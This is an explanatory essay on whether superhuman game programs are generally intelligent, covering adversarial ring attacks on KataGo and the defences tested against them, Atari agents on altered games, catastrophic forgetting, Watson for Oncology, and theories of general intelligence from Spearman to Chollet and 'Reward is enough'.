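The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it because they notice when someone is surrounding their stones. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat the adversary. This ordering is *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors, so giving each player a single rating cannot describe it. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it would rank as the strongest Go players in the world.

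Even at high levels of skill, results in Go aren't transitive when one player has been trained only to beat KataGo. Some researchers had expected this problem to fade as players improved. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive at higher levels of skill, which may be true of players who are all trying to play well.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also beat a top-ranked KataGo program after giving it nine extra stones. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, needed two extra stones himself to beat KataGo with more conventional play in 2026.

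Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any retraining, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although its search still assumed that it was playing KataGo. In an online discussion with Wu, a member of the research team pointed out that a player who won even 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the world's best 250. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand, and other people have used the ring attack against several more programs.

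### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to fix the problem. They wanted a program that wouldn't lose through blunders a person would avoid, and that an attacker couldn't learn to beat with little computing power.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence, training on known examples. From December 2022 they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%.

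Another attack needed no ring. KataGo let the adversary capture two stones, as if it could immediately take one back, but Go's rule against recreating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. The adversary was trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but it still lost to new variants of the ring attack. One of these came from an adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions and had used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo.

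For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a *transformer*, in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. They trained it from scratch by self-play to roughly the level of the best humans.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
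| Known positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth adversary did much better against deep search, but its training took 26% as much computation as the defender's. The attack on the transformer also required a lot of computation, because it started from the original adversary, which had taken about four times as much computing time to train as the transformer.

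The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. Passing information only between neighbours might make rings especially difficult for a network, but the transformer, which doesn't have that limit, was vulnerable too. The rarity of rings in self-play could still explain both failures.

In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them once they were known. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

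### Progress since 2024

In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates most of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but he calls the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in number of liberties and in the groups they are fighting. These features combine in too many ways for training examples to cover them all, so the network will still get some arrangements wrong.

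Changing the network's architecture can reduce the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines the type of layer KataGo uses with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70% against a conventional network and 24% against the combined one. That is a large improvement, but recorded games are a fixed attack, and Go programs that learned to resist fixed attacks have repeatedly lost to new ones.

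KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements in average play may also help against ring attacks, but the failure of the 2024 transformer is a reason to test the new networks with newly trained adversaries before assuming that they do.

### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

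These results may mean that KataGo lacks a concept that any amateur has. Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes even after training on many examples, though amateurs learn them easily. A novice can learn from a short explanation how to defend a ring, but the original KataGo could not do it after playing tens of millions of games against itself.

This gap is serious but narrow. KataGo's method for judging whether a group is safe gives the right answer in nearly all normal games, and people can also find these shapes confusing at first. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the example of the "two-headed dragon", a looped group that looks dead to many players but is alive. People are much better, though, at grasping the idea from a few examples and applying it to rings they haven't seen.

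The other interpretation is that KataGo is superhuman against every normal opponent, and that people would turn out to have similar weaknesses if anyone could search for them as thoroughly. In the discussion with Wu, one commenter imagined consulting a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. The commenter thought it debatable whether a person who then used that method would really have beaten Carlsen.

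The comparison is fair about the amount of searching. The adversary trained on about a million games, and no champion will ever play that many against one opponent without learning from them. Niemeijer played only 20 games in his series against Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him, so his failure to find a reliable weakness doesn't show that a trained adversary would also fail.

But the comparison leaves out how simple the winning method was. A frozen copy of Carlsen might well have a blind spot in some difficult opening, but it is much harder to believe that it would keep overlooking a threat that beginners can see and losing to someone who plays worse than a club player. People can also learn during a series, which protects them even when their play has weaknesses. The real Carlsen would work out what was happening after a game or two, whereas the frozen KataGo would lose the same way indefinitely.

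Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends on the opponent. On even terms, it is superhuman against professionals who play ordinary Go, including the best in the world. The 2022 version was not superhuman against Pelrine or other strong players who had learned the ring attack, and later versions have lost to adversaries trained specifically against them. Pelrine has also reproduced some of the newer attacks by hand, though *Adversarial policies in Go* says the two-stone trick is hard for people to learn when KataGo searches more.

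Anyone who claims that a game program is superhuman should therefore state whether its opponents could study it, for how long, and with what help. The program for limit hold'em is a rare exception because its exploitability is so close to zero that studying it would hardly help.

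## What happens when the task changes

A newly trained adversary gives KataGo an unusual opponent but doesn't change the rules of Go. When the task itself changes, three things might carry over: the trained system, which for a neural network means its weights; the algorithm that produced those weights, which people can run again on the new task; and the engineering lessons that one team passes to the next. The *Generals.io* agent, for example, used a training shortcut from Ataraxos but none of its weights. People may call any of the three "transfer", but only the first means that the finished system can do something new.

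### Atari agents in altered games

Video games are convenient for testing a trained system because researchers can change one detail and leave the rest alone. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a standard reinforcement learning program, on Breakout, then tested it on variations of the game without further training. They also tested their own program, a Schema Network, which learns separate rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick. It plans by working backwards from a possible reward to the actions that would produce it.

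| Variation of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Block of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. Its rules about balls and bricks were still true. A3C had learned which action to take on each screen, and many of those actions no longer worked with the paddle higher.

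However, Kansky and colleagues don't give A3C's score on the standard game, so nobody can calculate how far its performance fell. They trained A3C on 200,000 frames, about a thousandth of what DQN received, so it was probably far from superhuman. The Schema Network also received a list of objects instead of raw images. It is plausible that people have no trouble with these variations, but the team didn't test anyone.

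Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, fill most of these gaps. They tested agents trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames each, on versions altered by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most changes made the games easier or only changed how they looked. The team also recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each.

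To compare games with different scoring, the team calculated

change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

where M is the average score on the original game, R is the score from random play, and M′ and R′ are the same for the altered game. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With every car stopped, an agent trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 31 points to 7.6. Random play scores 0 on the original and about 0.5 on the altered version, so the change is

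((7.6 − 0.5) − 31) / 31 ≈ −77%

People doubled their score on the same version.

| Game | Alteration | PPO agent | Change | People | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 7.6 | −77% | 17.7 → 35.8 | +99% |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | −85% | −15.2 → −12.2 | +55% |
| Kangaroo | No enemies | 13,525 → 0 | −100% | 460 → 2,431 | +429% |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | −99% | 8.4 → 10.3 | +32% |
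| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | −98% | 997 → 674 | −37% |

An agent can play Pong well for the wrong reason. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to rely on it. When the opponent stands still, these agents miss the ball, even though the game would be easier for an agent that watched the ball. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a cue that works in training but has little to do with the task.

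People scored higher on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the study's 15 games. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man. They were beginners, and the PPO agent was far ahead of them on all five original games in the table, so only the changes in score can be compared fairly. Some of their improvement could also be due to practice, since they always played the original first. As beginners, they also had less skill tied to the original versions, and someone who had spent years in one Ms. Pac-Man maze might have struggled more in another. But practice can't explain why the agent, which was excellent at crossing a busy road, did so badly when the road was empty.

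IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, stayed above the expert human baseline on average across the altered games. It scored 35 on Freeway with the cars stopped, slightly more than on the original. But it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels performed well with new colours but usually failed when the gameplay changed.

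An overlapping team has since rebuilt many of the games from scratch, which allows changes that were impossible before, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) again found that agents usually did worse on altered games, including simpler ones. They caution that some alterations change the goal or the difficulty, so a lower score isn't always a failure to generalise. Their version also runs fast enough to train a PPO agent on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. An agent that fails on an altered game may therefore be quick to replace, because the same algorithm can train a new one.

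### Learning one game after another

Training the same network on a second game can make it abruptly lose its skill at the first. This problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, occurs because the new training changes weights the network used to play the first game.

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues measured this forgetting with sets of ten Atari games, chosen from those DQN could play at human level or better. They trained a single network on one game for a long stretch, then on another, sometimes returning to an earlier one, and regularly tested it on all ten. They capped each human-normalised score at 1, so a total of 10 would mean human level on every game. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. The network never learned to play more than one game at a time, even though the same kind of network could learn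 each game separately.

Their remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*, makes it harder to change the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. While the network learns task B, training reduces

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.2. If F is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the penalties are 0.5 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002, so training on the new task can change the second weight almost freely.

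With this penalty, a single network could retain the ability to play several games. It had help, including a component that identified which game it was playing and a small number of settings specific to each game. An older solution is to mix all the games during training, which prevents forgetting because the weights have to suit every game. But that requires storing the old experience or being able to play the old games again.

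Forgetting is still a research problem. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the 2016 paper, tested elastic weight consolidation on altered images of handwritten digits. The method greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. *ARROW* (2026) tests agents on six Atari games in sequence. Agents trained with one of the comparison methods forgot little but also scored poorly. Low forgetting can result from having learned very little, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without the game scores.

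### One algorithm and a new network for each game

AlphaZero's separate networks for chess, shogi and Go avoided forgetting, but nothing that one network learned could help another. Their inputs and outputs differ, so a Go position wouldn't fit into the chess network. According to Silver and colleagues, the chess network takes 119 grids of 8×8 squares as input and outputs probabilities for 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes 17 grids of 19×19 points and outputs probabilities for 362.

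The algorithm did carry over, but people had to write the rules of each game into the program. AlphaZero's search used those rules to work out the position after every move it considered. Its successor, MuZero, removed this requirement. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record across 57 Atari games.

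MuZero turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. One part of its network predicts how that list would change after a given action and what reward would follow. Another part uses the new list to suggest the next action and estimate the eventual result. This lets the program search several moves ahead without being given the rules or predicting what the board or screen will look like. Training only requires the predictions to be useful for planning, so the list can leave out scenery that doesn't affect the score.

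MuZero still has to play the real game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that MuZero doesn't consult the game while searching, but does whenever it takes an action. The game then supplies the next position and the reward, which MuZero learns from. In *MuZero* (2020), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues call the program a significant step towards general-purpose algorithms. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but DeepMind again trained a new network for every game.

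Ataraxos extends the pattern to games with hidden information. Sokota and colleagues used its techniques to build separate programs for three other games:

- In Barrage Stratego, the program won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.
- In Hanabi, players cooperate and can see everyone's cards except their own. The programs set new records for two to five players, and the two-player version needed about a hundredth of the computation behind the previous record.
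- In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, one player competes against a team of two. The program beat the two leading earlier programs.

Only the Barrage result compares a program with top human players. The other two show that the algorithm works well in very different games, but not that it is superhuman at them.

Even within ordinary Stratego, the team trained one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. They regarded these as unrelated tasks, and found that a different type of network and different training settings worked best for each. The same general method worked for both, but fitting it to each task still took skilled engineering.

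| Program | Simulator | Score | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Exact rules, for both training and search | Win, draw or loss | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go |
| MuZero | The real game for training and play, a learned model for search | Result or points | 20 billion frames for each Atari game, more than ten years of continuous play |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Custom-built simulator that can also restart from the middle of a game | Win, draw or loss | 163 million games |

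All three programs needed an easy way to practise, a score for how well they had done, and far more games than any person could play. A hospital has none of these. Doctors can't try a treatment a million times, and the result may take years to appear.

### Watson from the quiz show to cancer care

IBM's move of Watson into medicine is the best-known attempt by a company to turn a narrow success into a product for a different field. In 2012 IBM began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The resulting product, Watson for Oncology, took a patient's details and sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. It also listed articles supporting its choices.

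The system that won *Jeopardy!* couldn't advise on cancer care. IBM reused ideas from it, such as analysing text and ranking answers by the evidence for them. Those ideas had worked for the quiz because IBM had many thousands of old clues with undisputed answers. Cancer cases have no such set of answers, and specialists often disagree.

In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about the training of Watson for Oncology. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained it mostly on invented patients, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The treatments reflected those doctors' preferences. The documents also described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. For a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said this suggestion came from a test and involved no real patient.

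Published studies mostly measured how often the program agreed with local doctors, and the rate varied widely. At Manipal Hospitals in India, it agreed with a panel of specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A study in China found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer, partly because Chinese doctors used different drugs. These figures don't show whether the program or the doctors were right. High agreement may also mean that the program told doctors little they didn't know. Buyers needed a trial showing that patients did better when their doctors used the program, but no published trial showed this.

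University auditors found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project without putting the system into use with patients. They criticised the contracts and spending, and said they weren't judging the system's scientific merits. The centre had also changed its electronic records, and the system wasn't compatible with the new ones. These findings don't show that Watson gave bad advice, although the project is often cited as proof that it did.

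IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022. The failure shows that winning a quiz was very poor evidence that a treatment adviser would work, since the new product needed different data and a different measure of success, and had to fit into a hospital's routine. It doesn't prove that Watson's methods were useless in medicine.

### Why chess skill doesn't make people good at everything

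Human expertise is narrow too. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared.

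Chase and Simon concluded that years of play had taught the master thousands of familiar groups of pieces, each of which he could remember as a single unit, and that his memory in general was not unusually good. The study tested only three people, but later experiments supported its main finding. They also showed that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups appear by chance.

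Learning chess seems to do little for children's other schoolwork or their thinking in general. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed 24 studies of chess lessons in 2016 and found a modest average benefit for school results and thinking skills. But few of the studies had compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity, so the children might have been responding to the novelty or extra attention. In a wider review the next year, Sala and Gobet found that the better-designed studies showed little or no benefit. A randomised trial in 100 English primary schools also found that a year of chess lessons made no difference to mathematics results a year later.

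A grandmaster's chess skill may be almost as hard to apply to other tasks as Stockfish's. It would therefore be unfair to call a program unintelligent merely because its chess skill doesn't help it with anything else.

Simen Agdestein of Norway became a chess grandmaster and also played football for his country. Knowing chess openings presumably did little for his football, but his ability to learn applied to both, and learning football didn't erase his chess. He could start a new sport with a few explanations and some practice, and judge for himself whether he was improving. AlphaZero's algorithm can also learn another game, but only after engineers have chosen the inputs, supplied a simulator, defined the score and started a new network.

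## Theoretical reasons why skill at one task does not imply generality

Learning chess does little for a person's other abilities, but chess players still tend to do better than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports a gap of about half a standard deviation, which puts the average player ahead of roughly 69% of non-players. More skilled players also tend to be better than less skilled ones at solving new problems, processing information quickly, remembering things for a short time and using what they have learned. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out that chess need not be the cause, since abler people may be more likely to take up the game and excel at it.

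Someone who learns that a stranger is a chess grandmaster can reasonably expect the stranger to be better than average at learning law. The same reasoning does not apply to machines, so a program that can beat the grandmaster is not necessarily close to mastering law.

### Why people's test scores rise and fall together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists now call it the *positive manifold*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single number per person, known as *g* or general intelligence, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores on a set of tests.

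Psychologists still disagree about the cause. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare three explanations:

- One underlying cause, such as the brain's processing speed, affects performance on every test.
- Any two tests use some of the same basic mental processes, so a person who is good at those processes does well on both.
- Abilities help one another grow, which van der Maas and colleagues call *mutualism*. Language helps a child to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child to learn language.

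In their model of mutualism, each ability eventually settles at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Suppose vocabulary and reasoning would each reach 10 without help, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.3. Both settle at 14.3. In another person, vocabulary would reach 20 without help and reasoning would still reach 10. Their vocabulary settles at 25.3 and their reasoning at 17.6. Scores can therefore correlate across people even if they have no single common cause.

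Some direct evidence for mutualism comes from *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, which followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who scored higher in either vocabulary or reasoning made larger gains in the other.

None of these explanations applies to a chess engine. Stockfish has no brain whose speed affects both its chess and its vocabulary, it uses its search only for chess, and it has no other abilities that its chess skill could improve. The correlation among human scores supports predictions about people because they have similar brains and learn many things over a lifetime, so it doesn't support predictions about a machine built differently and for one purpose.

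Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, adds that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities they could also have used to learn many other things. Deep Blue's skill came mostly from its engineers' use of such abilities.

The same pattern appears among language models. Krakauer compared their scores on eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated. On a set of five benchmarks, a single number accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. But the comparison with people is loose, because newer models tend to be better at everything, many train on similar text, and developers try to do well on known benchmarks. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, a single number accounted for only 64% of the variation on four benchmarks, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

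*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) calls what language models share "artificial general ability", because researchers disagree about whether it counts as intelligence or only as achievement. A language model's score on one benchmark is some evidence about its score on another. That evidence comes from comparing language models with one another, so it doesn't apply to the chess engine Stockfish.

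### No free lunch

A well-known mathematical result seems to rule out general ability altogether. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In their setting, a problem is a function f that assigns a cost to each of a finite number of options. An algorithm a checks m different options, choosing each one in the light of the costs it has already found. If d is the list of costs it finds, then for any two algorithms

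Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers every possible f. An algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

A row of three boxes illustrates this. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Two players, Ann and Bob, may each open two boxes, and both start with the first. If it holds a prize, Ann opens the middle box next, and if it is empty, she opens the last box. Bob does the opposite.

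| Arrangements | Prizes Ann finds | Prizes Bob finds |
|---|---|---|
| Six in which full and empty boxes don't alternate | 7 | 5 |
| Two in which they do (prize–empty–prize and empty–prize–empty) | 1 | 3 |
| All eight | 8 | 8 |

Ann's method works better when neighbouring boxes tend to be alike, and Bob's works better when they tend to differ. If every arrangement is equally likely, neither method is better.

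The problems people face are certainly not a uniform sample of all possible problems, as Wolpert and Macready themselves say. Most of the problems people care about have a simple pattern. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and tomorrow's weather depends on today's. As the number of options grows, problems with any simple pattern become a tiny share of all possible problems. With 20 boxes, for example, the row changes between full and empty at most once in only 40 of the 1,048,576 arrangements. Wolpert and Macready add that structure helps only if the algorithm fits it, so merely knowing that some structure exists doesn't justify choosing one algorithm over another.

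The theorem also can't explain why Stockfish is narrower than a person. It applies equally to every search method that fits its assumptions, including any that people use, yet people can learn both chess and cooking. At most, it rules out a system that is better than all others at everything, and generality doesn't require that.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem in a more practical argument. They reason that a system with limited resources has fewer available for each task as it takes on more, and that training on unrelated tasks can make a network worse at each. They therefore doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either. This is a good reason to expect that, for many tasks, the best performer will be a specialist. But training on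 tasks that share structure can also improve performance on them, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, and a generalist that is slightly worse than a specialist at each task could still be very good at all of them.

### Universal intelligence

A formal measure of generality can show how a champion at one task might still score very low overall. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

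Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
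- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with invented complexities that are much smaller than the real ones.

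| Environment | K | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which of two buttons pays | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.00098 | 0.2125 |

The chess specialist plays chess perfectly, but the simple learner has an overall score more than 200 times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic agent that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that agent would earn at least some reward in many environments.

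This result depends on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The complexities also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a very short built-in command for chess, chess would count for much more. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice among reasonable languages makes little difference. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

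Even with different weights, a system can excel in one environment and fail in all the others. However, the formula is a definition, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens in real systems. Chollet also objects to measuring intelligence on a universal scale and thinks researchers should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet's main argument is that developers can raise a system's performance on a known task without making it any better at learning new ones. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's team did with Deep Blue's chess patterns, or supply more training data. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of the system's ability to learn.

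A lookup table is the extreme case of skill without generality. Suppose a table stores the answers to all one million additions of two numbers from 0 to 999, and answers any other question with the answer to the nearest stored one. A second system learns from 50 worked examples to add column by column and carry. Both score 100% on a test with numbers below 1,000. For 4,000 + 3,000, the table looks up 999 + 999 and returns 1,998, while the second system returns 7,000. Expanding the table to a hundred million entries would extend its range, but it would still have no method for adding.

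Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with, the experience it received, and how much the new situations differ from those it has met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. For a fair test, the tasks must be new to the developers as well as the system, or the developers could solve them in advance and build in the answers.

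With AlphaZero, the definition applies to the training algorithm, not the finished chess network. The network's strength shows that the algorithm can produce a strong chess player, but to judge the algorithm's intelligence, researchers also need to know how much practice it needs and how many kinds of task it can handle.

Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only valid one, and it doesn't capture how useful a system is. A system that learns slowly but eventually does a hundred jobs well could be far more useful than one that learns quickly but never gets very good. Efficiency is also hard to measure, since nobody knows exactly what knowledge people are born with. Aguilera Briones objects that ARC, the set of abstract puzzles Chollet built to test his idea, may measure skill at that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. These are good objections to using efficiency as the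 only measure of intelligence, but they don't weaken his point that developers can produce skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge.

### Fixed rules, clear rewards and cheap practice

Developers can most easily build a skilled system when the task has fixed rules, a clear score and easily generated practice, which are the features the game programs relied on. Chollet argues that a system with very little ability to generalise can master any task for which its developers can generate unlimited data, because it can see examples close to almost every situation it will face.

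Running a restaurant, like treating patients, has none of these features. Suppliers close, tastes change, and owners disagree about how much profit, good food and contented staff each matter. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. A program that had to practise in a real restaurant for that many evenings would need about 120,000 years.

This is the most useful of the theoretical arguments, because it helps predict where narrow systems will succeed. But a system can succeed without meeting all of its conditions. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures instead of a simulator. Chollet wrote in 2019 that 30 million recorded driving situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive by imitation. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so AI can automate tasks that don't meet these conditions, but success at Go was weak evidence about how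 long that would take.

### The first-step fallacy and Moravec's paradox

Success at one task doesn't show that a program is general, and it may not be a step towards a program that is. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned against treating any improvement, however small, as progress along a continuous path to human-like intelligence. He called this mistake the *first-step fallacy* and credited the idea to the linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus compared it to counting a climb up a tree as progress towards the Moon, since the climber gets closer but can never reach the Moon by climbing.

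The best objection to Dreyfus's warning is that some early successes do lead to the final goal. Early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred metres, and engineers reached intercontinental flight largely by improving them. Early language models could barely complete a paragraph, and developers greatly widened their range of abilities, partly by training larger versions on more text. The warning therefore doesn't prove that a particular method will stall, but people who expect the method to keep working need a reason beyond its first success, such as steady gains on many different tasks.

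*Moravec's paradox* is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are, while abstract reasoning is much newer and still takes conscious effort. If Moravec is right, people are poor judges of what is difficult for a machine, and a program that beats a chess grandmaster may still fail at tasks that people find easier than chess.

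The strongest objection is that the paradox may come from a selective list of examples. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but nobody calls these cases paradoxical. To find out whether the tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse, researchers would have to compare difficulty over a fair sample of tasks, and it isn't obvious how to choose one. Machines have also improved greatly at perception and movement. Sony's Ace can beat professional table tennis players, although it needs a special court full of cameras. The paradox is therefore a poor guide to what machines will never do. But the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people doesn't reliably show its difficulty for machines still holds, and it is enough to undermine the inference from skill at chess to skill at everything people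 find easier.

### Could maximising reward produce general ability?

The strongest theoretical case on the other side is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four DeepMind researchers including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. The paper proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence.

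"Reward Is Enough" argues that achieving a single goal can require many abilities. A squirrel that tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, climb, plan where to hide its food, remember where it put it, and mislead other squirrels that might steal it. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because it can't eat well without them. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for keeping a kitchen clean might have to learn to handle delicate objects, predict when people will make a mess, and persuade children to make less of it.

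The reward can be trivial. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new tools and eventually set up a company. On this view, designers don't have to add generalisation separately, because an agent in a complicated world keeps meeting new situations and can only go on earning rewards by applying what it learned in old ones.

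Researchers used to study Go's openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and found it hard to combine the solutions. AlphaZero received a reward only for winning, and it learned all of these skills together. Natural selection is perhaps an even better example of a single objective producing many abilities, since it favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, and it eventually produced people who can do mathematics.

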